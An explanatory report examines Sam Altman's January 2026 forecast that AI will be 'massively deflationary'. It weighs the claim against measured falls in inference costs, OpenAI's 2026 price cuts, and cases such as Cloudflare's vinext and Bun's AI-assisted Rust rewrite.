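# Sam Altman's January 2026 prediction that AI will be "massively deflationary"

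## What did Altman say at the town hall, and what does "deflationary" mean?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 26 January 2026, he spent about an hour at a livestreamed town hall answering questions from people who build products on AI models. One asked how AI could close long-standing economic gaps. Altman replied that AI was "going to be massively deflationary" and that most things would become much cheaper. A headline soon presented the remark as a promise that money would be worth far more.

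Deflation is a sustained fall in the general level of prices, so that money buys more each year. Cheap AI could lead to deflation in four steps, though Altman did not set them out as a chain at the town hall. Running AI gets cheaper; this makes software cheap to write; AI and robots then bring down the cost of other goods and services; and once enough prices are falling, the general level falls too. Each step can happen without the next. For example, computation could get cheaper while haircuts do not, and many products could get cheaper without lowering the average price. Altman was less precise than the headline about which of these steps he was claiming.

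### The town hall

Altman announced the session on X the day before. In the post, reproduced by ASCII.jp (2026), he called it "an experiment and a first pass at a new format" and asked developers for feedback on OpenAI's next tools. Benzinga, a financial news service, reported the announcement alongside developers' worries about rising costs and how abruptly OpenAI retired old models. The stream began on YouTube at 4 p.m. Pacific time, which was 9 a.m. on Tuesday in Japan. The time difference probably explains why some accounts date the event to 27 January.

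Valerie Chapman, the founder who asked about economic gaps, estimated that about 50 people were in the room. Altman alternated between their questions and others sent in on X. Much of the hour covered practical questions about making software, such as how to find customers, whether OpenAI would absorb a small developer's product, and why GPT-5 wrote clumsier prose than the model before it.

The fullest written account of the exchange is *"We really messed up"! Ultraman rarely live-streams "reflection"* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. ("Ultraman" is Altman; the two names share a spelling in Chinese.) It gives the questions and answers in order, but because it is a translation, it is a poor guide to Altman's wording. English-language reports quote parts of what he said.

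### The question and the answer

Chapman runs Ruth AI, a start-up that offers women career advice through AI. According to Wallstreetcn, she told Altman that the wage gap costs women about $1 million in income, and asked how AI could address economic disparities that had lasted for decades. Altman answered with a forecast about prices. In her own account, *Sam Altman told me AI should be 'an equalizing force in society.'* (Chapman, 2026), she also uses the gender wage gap as her example.

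Altman presented deflation as the main piece of good news but immediately acknowledged complications. He said he had thought about it repeatedly because one can imagine strange outcomes, such as all the money in the world going into self-replicating data centers. He did not explain why that would matter. Presumably, if AI companies bid for the world's power, steel and engineers, those things would become more expensive for everyone else.

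On balance, Altman expected prices to fall, for two reasons. AI was making progress on "work you can do in front of a computer", as Tangermann quoted him in *Sam Altman Says AI Will Cause Massive Deflation* for the technology site Futurism. Altman also thought robotics would soon do something similar for physical work. Together, he said, they would create "massively deflationary pressure".

Altman then said that things would get "radically cheaper", and quickly, except where social or government policy prevented it. His example, which also appears in Serious Insights' *Intelligence Too Cheap to Meter*, was building houses in San Francisco. The exception may be large, because housing is the biggest item in most household budgets and policy also affects the price of medicine, schooling, childcare and energy. Altman did not say how broadly he would apply it.

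After discussing prices, Altman said the "empowerment of individual people" would rise whether or not social structures kept giving the advantages to the same few people. He supported this with a forecast that by the end of 2026, a good idea and "a hundred or a thousand dollars of inference" would produce a program that "would have taken teams of people a year to do" (Stellar Moments, *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman*, 2026).

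Inference means running a trained AI model to get an answer or a piece of work. Two months later, Altman compared training a model to the 22 years a person spends growing up and getting an education, and inference to the second that person then takes to answer a physics question (Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*).

Reports of the software forecast differ on small points. Tangermann gives only the higher figure, $1,000. Stellar Moments places the forecast under an earlier question about whether engineers will keep their jobs. Wallstreetcn, Serious Insights and Tangermann all tie it to the deflation answer, where it makes most sense because that answer otherwise contains no numbers about AI. Altman did not say how fast prices would fall or when the fall would show, and he named no price index. Only the software forecast came with a deadline, so it is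 the only part of the answer that readers can check at the end of 2026.

Altman ended by talking about fairness. He said that making new products, founding companies and doing science would all cost far less, which "should be an equalizing force in society" and give people who had been treated unfairly "a really good shot". In the remarks that Tangermann quotes, he warned that this would hold only if nobody made a serious mess of the policy, and he thought somebody might. He also said that "you can imagine worlds in which AI really concentrates power and wealth" and that preventing this had to be one of the main goals of policy.

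Chapman treated the line about equalizing as Altman's answer, and her article quotes it without mentioning deflation. She heard "should" as a challenge to builders like herself, but judging by the surrounding sentences, Altman was mostly saying what he expected. His whole reply is ambiguous in this way because he described a likely future and a desirable one together, and linked them through policy.

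### What he said elsewhere in the session

People often mention the deflation remark with two other forecasts Altman made in the same hour. The first questioner asked whether cheap code would put software engineers out of work. Altman thought demand for their work would grow, and that people would increasingly use programs written for one person or a very small group. Later, an executive said cost stopped his company from running millions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Altman predicted that AI at the level of GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model at the time, would cost at least 100 times less by the end of 2027.

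Tarre (2026), in *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers*, reported both forecasts the next day, along with OpenAI's plan to slow its own hiring, but did not mention deflation. That omission was reasonable, since neither forecast is about the cost of living. The 100-fold figure concerns what customers pay for AI of a fixed quality, and the remark about personal software concerns what people will do with AI.

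In his deflation answer to Chapman, Altman relied on AI being able to do more kinds of work, at a desk and eventually with robots, rather than on the falling price of a token, the small unit of text by which AI companies usually bill. He did not argue that everything else would become radically cheaper because AI became 100 times cheaper, though the remarks can read that way side by side. Capability and token price are connected, since AI that can do a job still has to do it cheaply before prices move. But a company's AI bill could fall by 99 percent without the company passing any savings on to its customers, and a more capable model could undercut human labor even if token prices never fell.

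Another exchange at the session suggests a limit on deflation. An audience member complained that building a product had become easy but finding buyers had not. Altman agreed and said that human attention would stay scarce even in a world of radical abundance. Companies have to recover the cost of winning customers through their prices. If that cost stays the same while the cost of writing code collapses, software prices will fall by less than coding costs. Altman did not connect this to his deflation forecast, but it is a second exception alongside San Francisco housing, and one unrelated to policy.

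### Deflation, disinflation and a relative price fall

Tangermann writes in the headline that money will be worth more, and in the body of the article that it "becomes more valuable". Both are Tangermann's own words, outside quotation marks, and nothing in Wallstreetcn's version of Altman's answer corresponds to them. The inference is reasonable if Altman used "deflationary" in its textbook sense, because a dollar buys more when the general level of prices falls, but it doesn't follow if he meant something looser.

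Economists track the price level, the average price of what people buy, with indexes. The two main ones in the United States are the consumer price index (CPI) and the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index. Each combines thousands of prices and gives more weight to the things people spend more on. Inflation is a rise in the price level. People use "deflationary" loosely for several kinds of relief from inflation, and the example below shows how they differ.

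A hypothetical household spends $1,000 a month, $50 on software and $950 on everything else. Prices have been rising by 4 percent a year.

- Disinflation is a slowing of inflation. Suppose that over the next year prices rise by 2 percent instead of 4. The same purchases now cost $1,020. The household still pays more than before, only the increase is smaller than it had come to expect.
- A relative price fall means that one kind of good becomes cheaper compared with others. Suppose software halves in price, to $25, while everything else goes on rising by 4 percent, to $988. The purchases now cost $1,013. Software has had a spectacular year and the price level has still gone up, by 1.3 percent.
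- Deflation is a sustained fall in the total. Suppose the same purchases cost $980 after one year and about $960 after two. Now $1,000 buys roughly 4 percent more than it did at the start, and the household can say that its money is worth more.

A relative price fall can also produce disinflation, as it did when software halved in price and overall inflation dropped from 4 percent to 1.3 percent. It can even produce a single year of falling prices. If software became free, the household would pay $988, which is 1.2 percent less than before. But the next year there would be no software bill left to cut, everything else would rise by another 4 percent to about $1,028, and inflation would be back at 4 percent. For the price level to keep falling, price cuts would have to spread to the other $950 of spending and keep spreading.

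Altman's phrases describe different kinds of price change. "Radically cheaper", with housing left out, describes a fall in relative prices, where some things become cheap compared with others. "Deflationary pressure" is a weaker claim than deflation, because other forces can offset the pressure. Prices were still rising when he spoke. Tangermann noted that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had just held interest rates steady and cited "elevated" inflation. When prices are already rising, downward pressure first causes disinflation, meaning that prices rise more slowly, and it may never cause deflation.

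"Massively deflationary" is the only phrase in Altman's January answer that suggests deflation in the strict sense. The answer as a whole best fits a very large fall in the relative prices of a great many goods. This would amount to deflation only if those goods outweighed housing and the other exceptions year after year, and Altman did not say whether they would. His remarks on other occasions suggest that he did have the price level in mind, at least some of the time.

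### How the claim has changed since 2021

Altman had been making versions of this forecast for almost five years. In March 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he published an essay called "Moore's Law for Everything", named after the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. He argued that labor is the main cost at many stages of the supply chain, so AI that does the labor will lower the cost of goods and services. He asked readers to imagine everything halving in price every two years for decades. That is a fall of about 29 percent a year, which would be deflation by any definition if it applied to everything. He included housing among the things that would get cheaper. He paired the forecast with a plan to tax companies and land and share the proceeds among citizens.

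By February 2025, Altman's forecast had become more mixed. In an essay called "Three Observations", he predicted that many goods would fall dramatically in price, but that luxury goods and things in limited supply, such as land, might rise even more dramatically. That is a forecast about relative prices, and it leaves open whether prices would rise or fall on average. A month later, according to Tangermann, Altman told a closed-door Morgan Stanley conference that AI would have a deflationary effect on the global economy, which is again a claim about overall prices.

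Altman made a broader prediction in his summer 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with those two, plus good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else". He put less emphasis on prices than he later would at the town hall, but he included the same condition about governance and used the same reasoning, that two scarce inputs hold everything back and AI removes the scarcity.

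At the January 2026 town hall, Altman gave a shorter timescale than he had in 2021. He had written then of decades, but now he expected a year's worth of a team's software work to cost $1,000 or less within eleven months. His forecast for housing also changed. In 2021 he listed it among the things that would halve in price every two years, but in January he used it as an example of something that policy would keep expensive.

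In March 2026 Altman went further at a summit in Washington held by the asset manager BlackRock. He said he could imagine a productivity boom in which the quality of life kept improving and yet GDP, "in the way we currently measure it, goes down and down". GDP is the market value of everything an economy produces, so falling prices can shrink it even while people get more. He also said, "I don't know what it means to live in a forever deflationary world." A permanent fall in prices is deflation in the strict sense, so this is the clearest sign that he sometimes means the word literally. He raised it as a possibility, though, with the words "I can see a world where", so Fortune (2026) was putting it slightly too strongly when it reported that he had "predicted" it.

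In the same talk, Altman said OpenAI's business would come down to selling tokens, much as a utility sells electricity or water, and that the company wanted to make intelligence "too cheap to meter". But he added a condition that was missing from his answer to Chapman. If the industry failed to build enough data centers, it would be unable to meet demand, or else "the price gets really high" and AI would go mainly to the rich. On this account, cheap AI depends on supply growing faster than demand, which Altman expected to keep climbing steeply. He is also predicting the price of his own product, and a low price suits him only if OpenAI sells an enormous volume.

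His most recent statement came on a podcast that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz released on 6 December 2026. He said his rough view was that AI would be deflationary on a large scale, that society would become far richer, and that GDP might fall, according to the translation in APPSO's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* ("Altman: we are on the eve of the singularity", 2026). At the BlackRock summit he had said he could imagine both falling prices and a shrinking GDP. By December he expected the deflation, but still said only that GDP might fall.

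Altman has given the same explanation since 2021. Machines take over work that people are paid to do, which lowers costs and then prices. He has also said throughout that good policy is needed. His confidence about the pace has varied more. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that in the December conversation he told the hosts, Ben Horowitz and Erik Torenberg, that there would have to be limits on how fast and how far AI may go in improving itself. He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and said the conclusion was hard for him to accept. Such limits would presumably slow the fall in prices too.

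## How fast is the cost of running AI models falling?

At the January town hall, Altman predicted that AI at the level of GPT-5.2 would cost at least 100 times less by the end of 2027. To meet that forecast, the cost would have to fall about 11-fold a year for 23 months. The forecast applies to AI with GPT-5.2's level of ability, not to OpenAI's newest model at the time.

Altman's January prediction was little more than a continuation of a trend he had already described. On a Times podcast in February 2025, he said "the price for a given level of intelligence" falls about 10-fold a year once a model has reached that level, according to The AI Corner. At that rate, the price would fall about 83-fold in 23 months, close to his prediction.

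In March 2026 Altman gave a far steeper figure. According to Rev's transcript of the BlackRock summit, he said the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about 1,000-fold in the 16 months between o1 and GPT-5.4, or about 178-fold a year. OpenAI's o1 was its first reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before answering. Altman said he might have the timeline slightly wrong, and he probably did. *Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) dates the first o1 models to September 2024, 18 months earlier, which makes the rate 100-fold a year. He also introduced the number as one of many "amazing" statistics people like to cite, so it is better read as a striking case than as an average.

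### Independent measurements

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, published its latest estimate in September 2026 in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Roodman and Bye calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score at different dates over the past three years on five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

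Their most extreme example comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

Roodman and Bye also found that the decline slows over time. When AI first reaches a level of performance, the price of that level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold. They suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors and better technology bring the price down. This would help explain Altman's 1,000-fold figure, since o1 had only recently made it possible for AI to solve hard problems.

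*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT, gives a lower figure. It calculates the cost of running a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available token price, with data from April 2024 to November 2025. It estimates that this cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year for the models that offered the best performance for the money. The rate again varied widely. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold.

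Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can have a low price per token but use a great many tokens. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from March 2025, compared only token prices and put the decline at 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Epoch later called that estimate less than ideal, partly because it didn't account for reasoning models. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, at the opposite end of the 2026 estimates from the MIT group's, used measured costs per task. It concluded in August that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year before.

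All these figures depend on benchmarks, which may overstate how capable cheap models are. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains that developers often make small models by distillation, training them to imitate a larger model's answers. Distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and to be more brittle on other tasks. The price of dependable everyday work may therefore be falling more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score.

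### Why the cost falls

Better chips account for only a small part of the decline. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. At that pace, better chips alone would take more than eleven years to reduce costs 100-fold.

Most of the rest comes from getting the same answer with less computation. Better training, including distillation, lets a small model match an older large one, and a small model does fewer calculations for every token. Models can also learn to reason in fewer tokens. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that scored about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. One used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about 3-fold over those eight months.

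The software that runs finished models for customers is also improving. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens so that the large one can check them together instead of producing them one by one. OpenAI has started using its own models for this work. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), it credited GPT-5.6 Sol with rewriting low-level chip code, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20 percent, and with experiments that made token generation over 15 percent more efficient.

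Competition determines how much of the saving reaches customers. To separate its effect from that of technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so none can charge much of a markup. Prices for these models fell only slightly more slowly than prices for closed models. After also removing the effect of cheaper chips, they attributed about a 3-fold price decline a year to better algorithms, the largest single contribution.

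### What OpenAI charged in 2026

OpenAI sells its models in several sizes. Luna is small and cheap, Sol is larger, and Astra, new in September, is larger still. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) compiles the list prices in dollars per million tokens. Input is the text a model reads, and output is the text it writes.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
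| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol (three-month offer) | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 |

The best-known price cut, 80 percent off GPT-5.6 Luna, took effect on 30 July. It is sometimes dated to September, perhaps because the figure came up again in a clip of Altman that Wallstreetcn posted as *OpenAI准备继续“大幅降价”，不担心赚不到钱* ("OpenAI prepares to keep cutting prices sharply and isn't worried about making money"). Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that the mid-range Terra became 20 percent cheaper and that the price of Sol, then the most powerful version, did not change.

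These changes were unusually fast. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices had been halving every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. Luna's output price fell 12-fold in under three months, if GPT-6 Luna counts as the same product.

The price of a new ability can fall even faster. Astra launched on 3 September at $50 per million output tokens. On 29 September OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at $10, and Woolf, who tried both, found their performance comparable. But anyone who always bought OpenAI's most powerful model paid more in September than in June, because Astra cost more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

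The cost of using a model can fall even when its headline prices don't change. A coding agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, and AI companies charge a much lower "cache" rate for text the model has already processed. Woolf estimates that cached text accounts for 96 to 99 percent of coding agents' token costs. When OpenAI's rival Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it kept input and output prices the same but cut the cache rate by 75 percent. By Woolf's estimate, this made the model 70 to 75 percent cheaper to use for coding.

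### Why the bill can rise anyway

Suppose a company pays $10 per million tokens for an AI agent that uses 100,000 tokens to handle an insurance claim. Each claim costs $1 to handle, so 1,000 claims a month cost $1,000. A year later, the price has fallen to $1 per million tokens. But the company now has the agent read the full file, compare it with earlier cases and check its own work, which takes 2 million tokens, 20 times as many. Each claim costs $2, and the monthly bill rises to $2,000. If the results are good enough that the company gives the agent three times as many claims, the bill reaches $6,000.

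This example is consistent with Altman's forecast. The company could still buy last year's quality of work for 10 cents a claim, but it prefers something better. Many real customers have made the same choice. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because those models were bigger and reasoned for longer, even as the price of reaching any fixed score fell sharply. Woolf reports that at Vercel, a company that passes developers' requests on to AI models, the average cost of a token had dropped to 43 percent of its April 2026 level by October, but total spending had grown.

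Altman had to address the cost of AI in June, as Morales (2026) reported for Tom's Hardware in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'*. According to *AI成本从"无人在意"到"巨大问题"，Altman公开承认行业烧钱危机* ("AI costs go from 'nobody cares' to 'huge problem'"; Zhao, 2026), he told business customers that the subject had never come up at the start of the year. One of OpenAI's largest customers was now using about 100 billion tokens a month, roughly a million times what OpenAI's heaviest user had consumed six and a half years earlier. Uber's engineers had spent their 2026 AI budget in four months, after which the company imposed a hard limit.

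A finished task also costs more than its tokens. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article commented that real work includes retries, checks and a person who signs off the result, and expected the total price to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. The data firm Entelligence.AI looked at 2,444 companies and found that only 18 cents of each dollar they spent on tokens produced something of value to users, while 44 cents went on fixing bugs the AI had introduced, according to Xu (2026), in *补贴→Token计费→降价！OpenAI打响价格战，Token经济学拐点将至？* ("Subsidies, token billing, price cuts"). On those figures, companies spend more than five dollars on tokens for every dollar of token spending that produces something useful, not counting staff time.

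### Do prices reflect costs?

If AI companies are selling below cost, investors are paying for some of the fall in prices, and that part could reverse. There is evidence that they are selling below cost. Zhao reported in June that OpenAI was spending about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue and that the losses came mainly from inference. The same month, Xu relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was considering large price cuts to win business customers from Anthropic, though both companies were already losing billions of dollars.

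The July cut seems to be at least partly a result of this competition. The two engineering gains OpenAI quantified would together lower serving costs by about 30 percent, much less than the 80 percent price cut. OpenAI also cited years of other improvements, but it had set Luna's original price only weeks before. Its costs are unlikely to have fallen that much in that time, so it probably accepted a thinner margin or a loss. Woolf points out that at the old price, Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model.

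Altman has his own doubts about token prices. He discussed them in October 2026 on a podcast with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The episode page, Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), lists a chapter called "Token pricing is fake". 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), a Chinese translation of highlights from the conversation, reports that Altman strongly dislikes billing by the token. OpenAI had planned to quote a price for the whole task instead with its next generation of models, but customers objected. They preferred to pay by the token, even if padded answers cost them more, because they could at least see what they were paying for.

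Still, subsidies are too small to explain the long decline in prices. If OpenAI spends $1.35 to earn $1, it could break even by raising prices 35 percent, provided customers didn't leave. If prices fall 11-fold a year, they would cancel that increase in six or seven weeks. Prices for open-weight models provide another check, since a company that only hosts a model has little reason to sell it at a loss. In *How much do tokens really cost?*, Wickham (2026) looked at what competing hosts charge for Kimi K3, an open model not far behind the best closed ones, and thinks people who suspect heavy subsidies are mostly wrong.

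OpenAI eventually needs a profit margin on inference. Altman said in July that modest profits on trillions of dollars of inference revenue would pay for training new models, according to Long (2026), in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* ("Altman looks back on OpenAI's hardest year"). Under that plan, OpenAI could charge very low prices but could not lose money on each sale permanently.

### Is the forecast on course?

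Ten months into the 23-month period, the price of GPT-5.2-level work would need to have fallen about 7-fold to be on schedule. OpenAI's own comparison suggests that it may have fallen that much. In July, OpenAI said that Luna matched models that had been among the best a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task, a 17-fold fall in a year. The price has since halved again with Luna's successor.

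At Epoch's average rate of 13-fold a year, prices would fall about 136-fold over the 23 months. At MIT's 5- to 10-fold a year, they would fall only 22- to 83-fold, short of Altman's prediction. But GPT-5.2 had been out for less than two months when he spoke, and prices fall fastest for new abilities. If the annual rate declined steadily over two years from Epoch's 75-fold to its 4.7-fold, the total fall would exceed 200-fold.

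Altman will therefore probably be right about the price of matching GPT-5.2 on benchmarks and on routine, well-defined tasks. He could still be wrong if data centers fail to keep up with demand or if the small models that match GPT-5.2 on tests prove less reliable at work. In October, he told Collison that turning computation into useful results gets about 10 times more efficient each year. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow cost about $10 million, and he bet that the company could reproduce it for a hundredth of that within a year (both figures are from 虎嗅网's translation).

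Even if prices fell 100-fold, the executive who prompted the forecast could run millions of agents only if each one still used about as many tokens as in January 2026.

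## Can $1,000 of AI use replace a team's year of software work?

Altman predicted that by the end of 2026, a good idea and $100 to $1,000 of inference would be enough to create software that would have taken "teams of people" a year.

Altman didn't say how large the teams were, how good the software had to be or who would maintain it. The price covers only inference, so it leaves out the pay of whoever directs the AI. He also said only that people would be able to do this, so a few successes could be enough to prove him right. On that generous reading, the forecast has roughly come true for new versions of existing programs that come with thorough tests. The evidence is much weaker for original software, and the best-documented project that reached production quality cost far more than $1,000.

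### A web framework for $1,100

The closest match to Altman's prediction came within a month of the town hall. In February 2026, Faulkner, an engineering manager at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, used Anthropic's Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites. Faulkner reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that the work took less than a week and about $1,100 in tokens, and estimates that a team would normally have needed months, if not years. The new version, vinext, covered 94 percent of the functions Next.js offers developers.

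Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the design with Claude, then gave it one task at a time. Claude wrote the code and tests for each task, and when a test failed, it read the error and tried again. Some of its work was wrong, and Faulkner had to redirect it regularly.

Faulkner acknowledges that the project suited AI well. Claude's training data covered Next.js, Cloudflare could reuse thousands of the original's tests, and an existing tool called Vite handled some of the hardest parts. The project's "good idea" also included ten years of other people's design decisions.

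Much work also remained after the first week. Within days, the security firm Hacktron had confirmed 24 flaws in vinext and rated four of them critical, as it reported in *vinext* (2026). Cloudflare has since fixed them. Hacktron sells this kind of audit, but Vercel, the company behind Next.js, independently found some of the same problems. About 20 weeks after launch, vinext had only reached its first beta release and still couldn't build static pages in advance, which Next.js can do, according to *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1*.

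Even so, $1,100 in February is very close to Altman's upper figure, and the same work should be cheaper now. If the price fell 5-fold a year, the slowest rate in the MIT group's estimate, those tokens would cost less than $300 in December.

### What larger projects cost

Also in February, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he set 16 copies of Claude to work on a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a chip can run. They worked for two weeks and used just under $20,000 of inference. The 100,000-line result could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and passed 99 percent of most compiler test suites.

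It could not replace a real compiler, though. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from GCC, the standard compiler, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. It also relied on GCC for a few steps, and by the end new features often broke old ones. In a review quoted by Willison in *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, who created widely used compiler software, called it "a competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong undergraduate team might write.

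The best evidence of production quality comes from Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs and has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains that about 64 copies of Claude worked at once at the peak. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons the code was wrong.

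The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in inference at list prices. Sumner later counted 19 things the new version had broken, all since fixed, and 128 older bugs it had fixed. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the new version since June. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so both had an interest in a good result, but outside developers can inspect the code, and the company Prisma has used it in a public product.

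The coding company Cursor tried a larger project. Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that its agents spent a week building a web browser without human help, and that its chief executive, Michael Truell, said the result "kind of works". In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes hundreds of agents working on a single project and producing over a million lines of code and trillions of tokens. Even at 10 cents per million, the September 2026 input price of OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna, a trillion tokens would cost $100,000 before any discount for cached text.

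### Can an idea alone be enough?

Cloudflare, Carlini and Sumner all had an existing program to check their results against, which let them split a huge project into small tasks and repeat each one until it worked. For example, when Carlini's agents all got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, he had GCC compile most of the files and Claude's compiler handle the rest. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to involve the files Claude's compiler had handled, so each agent could hunt for a different bug.

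Someone with a new idea has no finished program to compare with. The programmer Armin Ronacher tried something closer to this in September, when he asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a version of Python with two major new features and let it organize the work itself. Ronacher (2026) writes in *Astra for Coding* that after 35 hours and around 4 billion tokens, Astra had produced "absolutely nothing of value". This was a single unsupervised attempt, and closer supervision might have helped. But Ronacher also found Astra's code poor in ordinary programming work.

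Latent.Space used more than 20 billion tokens with the same model and had a much better experience. Its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described the model as a fully capable AI engineer that costs less than $6 an hour. At $6 an hour, $1,000 buys about 167 hours. Five people together work roughly 10,000 hours a year, so Astra would have to do about 60 hours of human work every hour to meet Altman's forecast for a team of that size.

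A common measure of what agents can do alone is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that a model completes half the time. In February 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 14.5 hours, but only about one hour at an 80 percent success rate. Newer models have almost certainly raised both numbers, but a team's year of work is hundreds of times longer than 14.5 hours. Opus 4.6 also wrote Carlini's compiler, which shows that good tests can help a model complete much larger projects than it can reliably complete in one attempt.

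Work on a company's existing software is harder to check. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on private code from real businesses, on tasks such as getting bills right, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, completed 38.8 percent of the tasks in September. That percentage is rough because the benchmark has only ten tasks, but even so, a business would need to check everything the model did.

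Testability also helps explain why the showcase projects look so different from daily work. In *Cloudflare rewrites Next.js as AI rewrites commercial open source*, Gergely estimates that AI made creating vinext at least 100 times faster. Yet he also cites a conference talk from early 2026 in which the average efficiency gain people reported from AI tools was about 10 percent.

### Comparing Bun's cost with a payroll

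Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year to translate it by hand. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* notes that $165,000 is roughly one engineer's annual base salary at a mid-tier American company. Suppose taxes, benefits and equipment add 30 percent, so each engineer costs $214,500 a year. Suppose also that all three engineers had to spend another month fixing and reviewing the AI version, while the handmade version needed no such work.

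| Cost | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers during the translation | $643,500 | $10,000 |
| Inference | $0 | $165,000 |
| Fixes and review afterwards | $0 | $54,000 |
| Total | $643,500 | $229,000 |

On these assumptions, AI cut the cost by nearly two-thirds, to $229,000, which is still far more than $1,000. Inference is the largest part of that cost and the one falling fastest. At GPT-6 Sol's September prices, the same number of new input and output tokens would still cost about $19,000, even with cached text counted as free, and Sol might need more tokens to do the job.

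For vinext, by contrast, a week of Faulkner's time at the same rate of pay would cost about $4,100, nearly four times the token bill. Altman's forecast covers only inference, so it leaves out most of the cost of the project that comes closest to fulfilling it.

Nobody saved the $414,500 difference in Bun's case, either. Sumner writes that the team would never have spent a year translating the code by hand, because it would have had to stop improving Bun in the meantime. The realistic alternative was to keep the old code and keep fixing its bugs. AI made a new project affordable, so total spending on software went up.

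Altman expects this to happen widely. Someone who asked him about engineers' jobs raised the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total demand for it. According to Stellar Moments, Altman answered that better tools had always brought more people into engineering and that demand for software showed no sign of slowing. He thought software, counting programs people make for themselves, would account for a growing share of the world economy. Stellar Moments points out that more people could do engineering even if today's engineers lose their jobs.

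### Software for one person

Altman also predicted that most people would use software written for just them or a small group, and would keep changing it. He said he had stopped thinking of software as fixed. When he has a small problem, he now expects the computer to write some code and solve it immediately. Tarre calls these programs "micro-apps".

A landlord with four apartments, for example, might ask AI for a program that matches bank payments to tenants, and have it changed when a tenant starts paying weekly. No company would build and sell a product for that landlord alone. The landlord only needs to describe the problem and check the result.

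Altman didn't think people would replace everything this way. He doubted that anyone would want a new document editor generated on the spot, because people value interfaces they know. His evidence for the broader trend was that OpenAI employees who use Codex, the company's coding agent, had each built their own way of working with it. These employees are unusual because they work for the company that makes the tool and many of them can program.

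Personal software lowers the cost of living only when it replaces something people were paying for. The landlord's program might replace a subscription to property management software, or a spreadsheet and an hour of tedious work each month. In the second case, the landlord is better off, but no price has changed.

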